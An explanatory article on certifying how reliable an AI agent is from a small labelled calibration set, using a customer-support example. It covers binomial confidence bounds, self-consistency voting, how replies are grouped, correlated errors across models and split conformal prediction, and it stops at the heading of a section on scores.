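# Certifying the reliability of AI agents without labels on the test inputs

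## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Certifying an AI agent's reliability means estimating how often it is right, with a guarantee on how far off the estimate can be. But agents mostly work on inputs for which nobody has the right answer. Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customer support tickets. It has 5,000 new tickets, and no one has worked out the correct reply to any of them. It also has 100 old tickets on which staff have marked the agent's reply right or wrong. Can the company certify, from those 100 alone, how reliable the agent will be on the 5,000?

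Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, asks nearly this question, using ticket triage as one example and allowing only 50 to 100 human spot-checks as labels. The answer is yes, provided the way the 100 tickets were chosen meets one condition, but the resulting figure is lower than most people would expect.

### Agents, labels and two sets of inputs

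An agent is an AI system, usually a language model with prompts and tools, that takes an input and returns an answer or carries out a task. The company has black-box access to its agent if it can run the agent and see the outputs, but not the weights or internal probabilities. Anyone renting a commercial model normally has only this access. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present *Lumos*, a programming language for writing certificates. They argue that little besides black-box certification is practical, because methods that reason through a network's weights do not scale to modern language models and vendors of proprietary models do not release the weights.

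A label is a trusted verdict or reference answer that settles what counts as correct for one input. A verdict ("this reply was right") covers only the reply that the checker read, while a reference answer can also score later replies. Verdicts take less work to produce, and Mouzouni's spot-checks produce labels of this kind. For either kind, someone must first decide what counts as a failure. This is harder for agents than for quiz-answering models, because an agent may issue a refund or open a customer's file along the way. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count unauthorized actions and privacy breaches as failures alongside wrong outcomes. The company can certify only the text of the replies if that is all its staff checked.

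The company computes its certificate from the calibration set, which consists of n = 100 labeled inputs. The certificate applies to the test inputs, which the agent runs on but which have no labels.

### Exchangeability

Results on the 100 old tickets can be applied to the 5,000 new ones only if both sets came about in the same way. The standard assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and test cases together does not change their joint probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an equivalent definition: if we know the collection of values but not their order, every order is equally likely. A new ticket is then no more likely to be the hardest of the 101 than any one of the 100 calibration tickets.

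If the company puts all its tickets in one pile, draws 100 at random for staff to check, and leaves the rest as test inputs, the random draw guarantees exchangeability, whatever the tickets are like. Mouzouni points out that this works for random subsampling from any fixed dataset, even one assembled by hand. The certificate then covers only that dataset.

Now suppose the head of support picks the 100 tickets, choosing hard ones to give the agent a proper test. In the full stream, 80% of tickets are routine and the agent gets 95% of those right, while the other 20% are hard and it gets 60% of those right. Its true success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 88%. On the hand-picked tickets it will score near 60%, which is far too low but errs on the side of caution. Picking routine tickets is worse because it makes the agent look more reliable than it is. The agent will score about 95%, and even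 the cautious lower bound described below would be near 89.8%, above the true rate. Checking more routine tickets increases the error, because the bound moves closer to 95%.

The company faces a less obvious version of the same problem because its labelled tickets are old. If the product, the customers or the agent have changed since, the old and new tickets are not exchangeable, even if the old ones were sampled fairly. Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025) review such methods for wireless networks in *Conformal Calibration*. They call conditions "nominal" when test inputs come from the same population as the calibration data, and warn that actual conditions may differ. If it can choose, the company should draw its 100 from the new tickets.

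Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Angelopoulos and his co-authors give the example of two yes/no outcomes that differ three times out of four, with both orders equally likely. Swapping the outcomes leaves their joint distribution unchanged, yet knowing one helps predict the other. The bound in the next part relies on independence, the stronger assumption.

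### An estimate and a certificate

Say the staff marked 90 of the 100 replies as right. Then 90% is an estimate, the best single guess at the agent's success rate. Another random 100 replies might have given 86% or 94%. A certificate is a claim that comes with a limit on how often the method that produced it goes wrong. For a success rate, the natural form is a confidence lower bound. This number is computed from a sample and lies below the true success rate in at least a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%.

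The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, starts from a sceptic's question. How bad could the agent be and still get 90 or more out of 100 by luck? If its true success rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of k or more successes in n cases is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

This chance rises with p, and the lower bound is the value of p at which it equals 5%. For k = 90 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.836, so the company can certify 83.6% rather than the 90% it would have estimated. The bound equals the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, here 90 and 11, which statistical software can compute in one line. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the general form of this formula.

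The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated samples. If many companies each drew a fresh random sample and computed the bound, at most one in twenty would get a number above its agent's true rate. This does not mean that this company's agent has a 95% chance of being better than 83.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly misread confidence intervals this way.

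Bowyer and her co-authors mainly criticise the textbook shortcut, which treats the sample average as normally distributed. For 90 out of 100, the shortcut gives a lower bound of about 85.1%, which is too high. In their simulations with 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The shortcut fails at a perfect score, where the standard error is zero and the bound is 100%, whereas the exact method gives 97.0%. For everyday use, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval gives the company a lower bound of about 84.0%. For a certificate, the exact bound still seems the better choice, since its coverage never drops below the stated level and it is less than half a percentage point lower than the Wilson bound here.

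Increasing the sample size raises the bound slowly. With 900 correct answers out of 1,000, it would be about 88.3%. High targets require many test cases even if the agent makes no errors. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) calculates that certifying 99% reliability takes 299 cases with no failures, or 473 if one failure is allowed.

The same paper counts each long input as one case because errors within an input may depend on each other. Each input holds about 43,700 events, and the model passes only if it reads every one correctly. Errors on support tickets may also depend on each other. If one outage produced 40 of the company's 100 tickets, the agent probably got nearly all 40 right or nearly all 40 wrong, so the calibration set holds far less evidence than 100 independent tickets would.

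Chaudhary and colleagues use programs that generate random prompts from a distribution the user has written down, so independence holds by design. They found, for instance, that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gives safe driving responses at most 10% of the time in scenarios with a right turn in the rain. This result is firm for the scenarios in their program, but real streets have a different distribution, and extending the certificate to them requires a further argument.

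### Where the labels sit

If every test input has a label, the company has a labelled benchmark and can score the agent by counting its correct answers. The score is exact for those runs and uncertain only when used to estimate performance on other inputs. But labelling all 5,000 live tickets would mean doing much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

If the labels are on a separate calibration set, the company must infer from one group of tickets to another, and this inference relies on exchangeability. The company can use the binomial bound or Mouzouni's *reliability level*, which is the number of calibration inputs whose most frequent answer is correct, divided by n + 1.

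In the remaining case, there are no labels anywhere. The company can still measure, for example, how often the agent gives the same answer across runs, whether other models agree with it, and how a model acting as judge rates its replies. None of these measurements can certify correctness without assumptions about how the agent errs.

To see why, suppose a ticket asks whether a customer can return a product after 45 days. The agent finds a 30-day limit on the help page and answers no on every run. That answer is correct if the limit is still 30 days, but wrong if management raised it to 60 days last week and forgot to update the page. The ticket, the page and the agent's replies are the same in both cases, as are the replies of any other model that reads the page. The same argument applies to every ticket, so any set of recorded outputs is consistent with every answer being correct and with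 every answer being wrong. A procedure that uses only inputs and outputs must return the same figure in both cases. A lower bound of 80% on accuracy would be false if every answer were wrong, so the only lower bound valid in both cases is zero.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version for classifiers. Without further assumptions, one can identify accuracy on new data only if what one already knows determines how the correct answers there depend on the inputs. This holds even with perfect knowledge of a *labelled* source distribution, so the company can't use its 100 labels to estimate accuracy on the new tickets if the rules for old and new tickets can differ arbitrarily. Exchangeability rules out such differences. This assumption is convenient because it concerns how the company selected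 its tickets, which the company controls, and not how the agent makes mistakes.

People who work without labels have to make that second kind of assumption. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows how to recover the accuracies of several yes/no classifiers from their predictions alone, provided that they err independently. For example, suppose three equally accurate classifiers, each better than chance, agree pairwise on 68% of inputs. If their errors are independent, two classifiers with accuracy a agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and setting this to 0.68 gives a = 0.8. Now suppose the true answers were flipped on a random half of the inputs where all three agree. The predictions and agreement rates would be the same, but each classifier's accuracy would be about 55%. The estimate would still be 80% because it relies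 on the independence assumption, and nobody could detect the mistake from the predictions.

Different language models' errors are unlikely to be independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, most of them from professional exams. On the 4,264 questions common to both, the models made 282 shared mistakes, while independent errors would have produced about 45. The odds of error were about eight times higher when a model's answers were inconsistent across reworded versions of a question. But 60% of all wrong answers were highly consistent, and consistency could not distinguish these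 from consistent correct answers.

If two judges give opposite verdicts on the same reply, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this without an answer key. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses such disagreements to detect unreliable judges. In its example, two graders had each compared 25 pairs of model answers. Corrada-Emmanuel checked every possible tally of correct answers and showed that the graders could not both be more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict. Disagreement can therefore prove, without labels, that at least one judge in a group is unreliable, but when the judges agree, they may still all be wrong.

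A collection of replies known to be good is not enough either. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives an endless stream of true statements and must eventually decide whether a model ever produces false ones. For most collections of possible worlds, no such detector exists, because a statement that has not yet appeared in the stream may be false or may be true and appear later. If the stream also includes false statements, marked as false, a detector exists for every countable collection. These results concern what is possible in the limit, so they do not show whether 100 labels are enough. They do suggest that a company that archives only its approved replies is discarding its more valuable labels, those on the replies it rejected.

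### Why labels are scarce

Good labels take expert time. Bowyer and her co-authors cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. Zhang and colleagues report that in finance, data restrictions and compliance rules often prevent firms from sharing correct answers. Corrada-Emmanuel observes that the people in charge do not understand some tasks well enough to grade them. With agents, the checker may also have to review a series of actions as well as the final reply. Given these obstacles, test sets for agents are often small. One benchmark of tool use that Bowyer and her co-authors examine has 20 questions, and an agent that answered all of them correctly would earn a lower bound of only 86.1%.

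## What repeated runs of an agent show and what they miss

The company can learn something about its agent before anyone checks a reply by running it several times on the same ticket. Mouzouni's procedure first runs the agent K times on each input, groups the replies that give the same answer, and ranks the groups by size, so the most frequent answer comes first. These steps need no labels, so the company can apply them to all 5,000 new tickets. The procedure uses labels only later, when it combines the rankings with the staff's verdicts on 100 tickets to get a reliability level.

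Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced voting over repeated runs in 2022, under the name self-consistency, to get better answers from a language model. The reasoning is that when a model is unsure, its wrong answers will scatter and the right one will stand out. Voting often raises accuracy, but agreement between runs is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right, even though the same reasoning suggests otherwise.

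### Running the agent several times

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Mouzouni uses a temperature of 0.7 and 10 runs per input in the main experiments. At a temperature of 0, the runs would be nearly identical, so counting them would be pointless. An agent that can take actions also needs a test mode, because otherwise ten runs on one ticket might issue ten refunds.

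The runs should be independent once the input is fixed. Ten runs that share something, such as a cached response, provide less information than ten independent runs. Mouzouni gives the effective number of runs as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.2, ten runs provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones.

### Three ways to group answers

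Suppose the replies to a ticket about a late return include "No", "Returns close after 30 days" and "You can't send it back any more". All three mean no, so a useful count has to group them as one answer. This grouping can fail in two ways. Under-merging splits one answer into several groups. If 60% of runs give the right answer, split evenly between two wordings, and 40% give a wrong answer in a single wording, the wrong answer forms the largest group. Over-merging puts different answers into one group, so that "yes" and "yes, but only for store credit" count as agreement.

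The simplest way to group answers is with fixed rules. A program extracts the final number or option letter, strips units and formatting, and compares what is left. This works well for arithmetic and multiple choice, but it can separate free-text answers that mean the same thing. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used exact matching on two sets of trivia questions, and the matching counted paraphrases as different answers. Rules can also group answers that differ. Mouzouni puts every reply that the program cannot parse into a single "invalid" class, which can become the most frequent answer if the agent often ignores the requested format.

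One way to group free-text replies is to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and link any two replies whose embeddings are similar enough. Linked replies form a cluster. The user has to choose the similarity threshold. A threshold that is too strict separates replies that mean the same thing, and one that is too loose groups replies that don't. Similarity is also only a proxy for having the same meaning, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out. For example, "You can return it" and "You can't return it" can have similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings. Two quite different replies can also end up in the same cluster if a chain of similar replies links them.

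The remaining option is to have a language model compare the replies. Often this is a small model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another. Two replies count as the same answer if each entails the other. Ten replies per ticket make 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 checks, so the company would need 450,000 checks for its 5,000 tickets.

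When replies contain extra details, entailment puts some replies that give the same answer into separate groups. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a set of runs that almost unanimously named Canberra as the capital of Australia, but several added invented facts. The short answer does not entail those facts, so the replies ended up in separate groups and the model looked almost maximally uncertain. Extracting the short answer before comparing replies solved the problem. On code, entailment makes the opposite error and groups together programs that behave differently. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), it put all the programs written for a task into one group on over 80% of Python and SQL tasks, while grouping them by behavior produced many more groups.

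A general-purpose language model can also do the grouping. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found this method about 94% accurate on short factual questions. Most errors came from long-winded refusals that the model failed to group together. That accuracy is good enough for many purposes, though short factual answers are easy to group.

More sophisticated grouping does not always help. When *Anchor and Check* replaced exact matching with a small entailment model, the AUROC of every agreement-based method fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 50%. Mouzouni recommends fixed rules wherever they are feasible. Where they aren't, Mouzouni suggests regrouping random subsets of the replies, varying the threshold slightly to see whether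 the winner changes, and having a person read a sample of the groups. For support tickets, having a person read a sample seems the most useful check, since a grouping can be perfectly stable and still treat "yes" and "no" as the same answer.

### How far voting reduces error

Let p be the probability that a single run on a particular input gives the right answer, and suppose p is above 1/2. The right answer can lose the vote only if it gets half of the votes or fewer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives

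$$P(\text{most frequent answer is wrong}) \le \exp\!\left(-2K\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2\right).$$

For p = 0.7 and K = 10, the exponent is −2 × 10 × 0.04 = −0.8 and the bound is 0.45. This is higher than the 30% error rate of a single run, so the bound is not useful here. If there are only two possible answers, the actual chance that the right one fails to get a majority is much lower, about 0.15. Most of that comes from five-to-five ties, and if a coin toss settles these, the vote is wrong about 10% of the time.

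To push the bound below 1%, K must be at least ln(100)/(2 × 0.04), which rounds up to 58 runs. An exact binomial calculation shows that 31 are enough. The company can use the formula to see how the number of runs depends on p, but if it uses the formula to set that number, it will do more runs than it needs.

A more serious limitation is that each input has its own p, and nobody knows its value. Suppose two agents are both right on 70% of single runs. Agent A has p = 0.7 on every ticket, and voting over ten runs raises its accuracy to about 90%. Agent B is always right on 70% of tickets and always wrong on the other 30%. Voting doesn't help agent B, because its ten runs always agree. If the company looked only at agreement, it would prefer agent B, although agent A is more accurate with voting.

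### Voting when single runs are usually wrong

Mouzouni also states that when p is 1/2 or less, voting drives accuracy on that input to zero as K grows. This is incorrect, because the winning answer needs more votes than each rival, not more than all of them combined. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each. With three runs and random tie-breaking, the vote is right 44.8% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run, and with enough runs it is almost always right. Voting fails in the long run only if some single wrong answer is at least as likely as the right one, for example if the wrong answer has probability 0.45 and the right one has 0.4.

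The proof wrongly assumes that a right answer with p below 1/2 can at best tie with a wrong one. Mouzouni's own theorem on early stopping requires only that the top answer be more likely than the runner-up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) likewise calls voting on "right" versus "wrong" the pessimistic case for open-ended answers, since the wrong votes can be split among different answers.

Hoeffding's inequality covers this case too. If the right answer's probability exceeds that of each of m wrong answers by at least g, the chance that any wrong answer gets at least as many votes in K runs is at most m·exp(−Kg²/2). With two answers, this is the bound given above. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, voting works but slowly, and the bound guarantees a 99% chance of the right result only after 286 runs.

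With the correction, voting looks better than Mouzouni's account suggests. It suits an agent that is often wrong, provided its wrong answers vary widely. Voting is risky when an input has one wrong answer that the agent tends to repeat, such as the 30-day limit from the outdated help page.

### Error rates from one run to twenty

Mouzouni measured how often GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was wrong on five benchmarks. The table gives the error rates in percent.

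| Benchmark (test inputs) | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming (82) | 35.4 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| TruthfulQA, open questions (409) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| BigBench, film recommendations (125) | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (500) | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge (500) | 21.2 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

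Mouzouni reads these figures as a steady decline with K on the two benchmarks where the model is most accurate. Even there, the gains from 1 run to 20 are small, with wrong answers falling from 32 to 23 on GSM8K and from 14 to 9 on TruthfulQA. Some of this could be chance. On average, two runs with random tie-breaking are right exactly as often as one run, so any difference between the columns for K = 1 and K = 2 is noise. On TruthfulQA that difference is four answers, nearly as large as the whole improvement from 1 run to 20.

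On the other three benchmarks, voting barely changes the error rate. Like agent B, GPT-4.1 makes most of its errors there on inputs that it gets wrong on most or all runs. Where voting helped, five runs captured most of the benefit, so the company has little reason to pay for twenty.

### Stopping early

If the first several runs on a ticket all agree, further runs seem wasteful. Mouzouni proposes to stop after run k as soon as the lead of the top answer over the runner-up, as a share of the runs, exceeds

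$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\!\left(2\,|C|\,k^2/\delta\right)}{k}},$$

where |C| is the number of answer groups and δ is the accepted chance of stopping on an answer that is not really the agent's most likely one. The k² is there because the rule looks at the count after every run, and each look is another opportunity to be fooled by a lucky streak.

Mouzouni reports that, with δ = 0.05 and at most 20 runs, this rule used between 9.7 and 11.1 runs on average, saving 45% to 52% of the runs with practically no loss of accuracy. But the printed formula cannot produce these savings. The lead can never exceed 1, and even if every run gives the same answer, the threshold is still about 1.004 after 19 runs. It first drops below 1 at run 20, the last run allowed. The experiments must therefore have used a looser rule than the published one, and the 5% error guarantee does not apply to that looser rule.

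The stopping rule's savings also depend on comparing it with 20 runs per input. Mouzouni's main results use a fixed 10 runs per input, which is about as many as the stopping rule uses and gives almost the same results, so choosing K = 10 is the simplest way to halve the number of runs.

*CITE* (2026) presents a method that limits the chance of wrongly certifying an answer as the agent's single most likely one, however the user decides when to stop. An earlier method by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan certifies a stronger condition, that the agent gives the answer more than half the time. Both methods describe how the agent would answer over an unlimited number of runs. For the return-policy ticket, such a certificate would correctly state, with high confidence, that the agent's answer is no.

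### When the grouping uses the correct answers

For two of the five benchmarks in the table, the grouping was not label-free. HumanEval asks for short programs and includes unit tests that check their outputs. Mouzouni ran each program against these tests and sorted the runs into pass and fail. For TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into correct and incorrect. The "most frequent answer" on these two benchmarks therefore indicates whether most runs were right.

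A unit test written for the task serves as a label. Mouzouni ran unit tests on the test inputs as well as the calibration inputs, so the HumanEval test inputs were in effect labelled. The result is therefore little evidence of how the procedure would work on programming tasks that have no tests. Voting is also unnecessary when tests are available. At least one of 20 programs passed on 73% of the problems, so returning any program that passes would be right on that share, whereas "pass" was the most frequent group on only about 65%.

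Sorting programs by pass and fail also changes what agreement means. Twenty programs that fail in twenty different ways fall into the same group and look unanimous, whereas grouping them by their answers would show that they disagree. Running the programs on the same inputs and grouping those with identical outputs requires no labels.

The TruthfulQA case depends on how good the judge is. If its verdicts are reliable, they amount to labels on every test input. Otherwise, the company has only counted how often GPT-4.1 accepts GPT-4.1's replies. Mouzouni offers three defences. The first is that the judge runs at a temperature of 0, so it works like a fixed rule, but a fixed rule can make the same mistake every time. The second is that results were similar when it graded models from other companies. This addresses bias towards its own replies, but the judge might still accept a popular misconception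 from any model, which is the kind of error TruthfulQA tests for. Third, Mouzouni argues that grouping errors do not invalidate the guarantee that calibration provides. But that guarantee concerns answers that count as correct, and on this benchmark the judge's verdicts determine which ones do.

A grouping can also depend on labels in less obvious ways. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting made-up answers about images, sets its similarity threshold to the value that best separates right from wrong answers, which someone must have marked. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trains its embedding model on pairs of answers, treating two correct answers to the same question as equivalent. Both practices are fine if the labels come from separate data. But the company should not tune its grouping on the 100 tickets it uses for calibration, because the grouping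 would then fit those tickets better than the new ones, and the two sets would no longer be exchangeable.

A quick way to detect this problem is to ask whether the company could run the grouping on a ticket that arrived a minute ago. It could if the grouping only requires extracting a number or comparing two replies, but not if it requires running unit tests that don't exist for that task.

### When one model repeats its mistakes

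Grouping the replies accurately cannot reveal an error that the agent makes on every run. It may even make the error look more convincing, because all the wrong replies end up in one large group.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they asked it the same question 15 more times. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 replies meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of their mistakes.

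Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, a popular measure of how much a model's replies vary in meaning. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. This gap is partly true by definition, because they selected the self-consistent errors for having no disagreement among replies, and semantic entropy detects errors by that disagreement. The trend with model size is more informative.

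In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected for an assignment, with 50 runs per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Agreement between runs correlated weakly with correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level on 62% of its entries, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

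The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so the precise percentages are somewhat uncertain. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions, this time recording the versions, and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed across runs more often than the smaller model's but were no more accurate. A company that compared these two models by agreement alone would have picked the larger one without gaining accuracy.

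With small models, voting can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions in a hard test. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Compared with a single run, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were mostly small and the gains large. If a model is right on 10% of runs and gives one wrong answer more often, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If it is right on 50% of runs and its wrong answers vary, voting can raise its accuracy by 50 points.

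Bahuguna does not explain why agreement predicts correctness so badly. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) partly explain it in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They used one set of runs to estimate how often the model gives each wrong answer to each question. They then simulated independent runs with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in another set of real runs that had reached a wrong result. In Ding's data for GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Letting the frequencies vary between batches of runs more than accounted for the rest. For five models with downloadable weights, the simulation with fixed frequencies reproduced practically all of the agreement.

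So the runs behave much like independent draws from a distribution whose most likely answer is wrong. The independence assumption behind the voting bound roughly holds, but more runs only make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

Newer models usually reason at length before answering, which can make their wrong answers more alike across runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the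 runs were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. For voting, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Someone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness will therefore see fewer errors with reasoning on, but a larger share of those errors will be unanimous.

Results from stronger models fit this description. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) ran several models five times on each question of the American law school admission test. On an official test with 77 questions, GPT-5 missed two, and all five runs agreed on the wrong answer to both. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting raised its accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. Voting corrected 18 of about 28 errors and introduced none, though the paper describes the improvement as negligible. Comparing the five runs could not reveal most of the remaining errors.

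### When different models share mistakes

An obvious remedy is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using every pair on each of two public leaderboards. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard with up to ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies.

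The 9.6% and the 60% measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and those questions had few wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly, and the answers were free text. A second model is useful mainly because it may correctly answer questions that the first gets wrong. When both are wrong, they will often give the same wrong answer.

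Random picking is also too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options would tempt anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by using the other models' errors to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair's shared error, where 0 means no more than expected and 1 means the maximum possible. They also measured how differently the models write by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their outputs. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 on average and the least similar 0.086, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess shared error but did not remove it.

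Using models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, pairs of models from the same company agreed on errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Hossain and colleagues found that judge models from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, with each model answering each question once at a temperature of 0. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right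 on 90.5%. Flaws in the questions caused some of the shared failures. Two of the ten hardest asked about a government resolution that the models had not received, and one contained a contradictory figure.

Majority voting beat the average model by nearly ten points in the study by Manrique and colleagues, so their conclusion that it does not help is too strong. The 15 models had accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of about 75%, and the vote did better than 11 of them. A company without labels does not know which model is best, so the vote is a reasonable choice. But the vote's success rate was far below what a vote among 15 independent models of this quality would reach, which means that nobody can calculate its reliability from the number of models that agree.

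They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer but voting fails to extract it. The figure is weak evidence for this, because at least one of fifteen models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

Agreement between models can still be useful when they make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that selecting answers by agreement between models can give better results than using a specially trained scoring model, and that the decisive factor is whether the models' errors are independent. But checking this for a given task requires labels.

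### Agreement as a way to compare models

The strongest evidence that agreement tracks accuracy comes from whole datasets rather than single answers. Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, had four language models assign texts to categories, such as the intent behind a banking query, and compared each model's answers with those of a much simpler model. Across ten datasets, the ratio of agreements to disagreements correlated strongly with each language model's accuracy, with coefficients from 0.72 to 0.93. A company could use such a ratio to identify which kinds of ticket its agent handles badly.

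It works less well for choosing a model. The model with the highest ratio was the most accurate on six of the ten datasets, but on the other four it was between 0.2 and 7.8 percentage points less accurate than the best model. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest ratio on all ten, so a company that always picked Gemini would have done equally well. The method also needs labels, because the simpler model learns the categories from a labelled sample of 5% of the texts. For 5,000 tickets that would be 250 labels, more than twice as many as the company has.

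## From a labelled calibration set to a reliability level

To find out how often its agent is right, the company needs the 100 tickets that staff have checked, because agreement between runs does not measure accuracy. Mouzouni combines these tickets with the agreement between runs using split conformal prediction, a general method for producing sets of candidate answers that contain a correct one with a probability the user chooses. The method works with any kind of model and is easiest to follow on an image classifier.

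### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start with a program that classifies photos by giving every class a probability. These probabilities may be far off, so the user checks them against a calibration set of, say, 500 photos whose true classes are known. The method is called "split" conformal prediction because these photos are kept separate from the ones used to train the program.

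The user gives each calibration photo a score, with higher scores for photos on which the program did worse. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true class. If a photo shows a fox squirrel and the program gave that class a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3. The user then sorts the 500 scores and picks a cut-off near the top. For a miscoverage level of α = 10%, the cut-off is the 451st smallest score, because 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451. The calculation uses 501 because it counts the new photo along with the 500 calibration photos.

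Suppose the 451st score is 0.85. The prediction set for a new photo then contains every class that scores 0.85 or less, meaning every class with a probability of at least 0.15. This set will contain the true class with a probability of at least 90%.

The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are nonsense, though the sets are then useless. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the sets will be random collections of classes, just large enough to contain the true class as often as the guarantee requires.

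### Scores for a black-box agent

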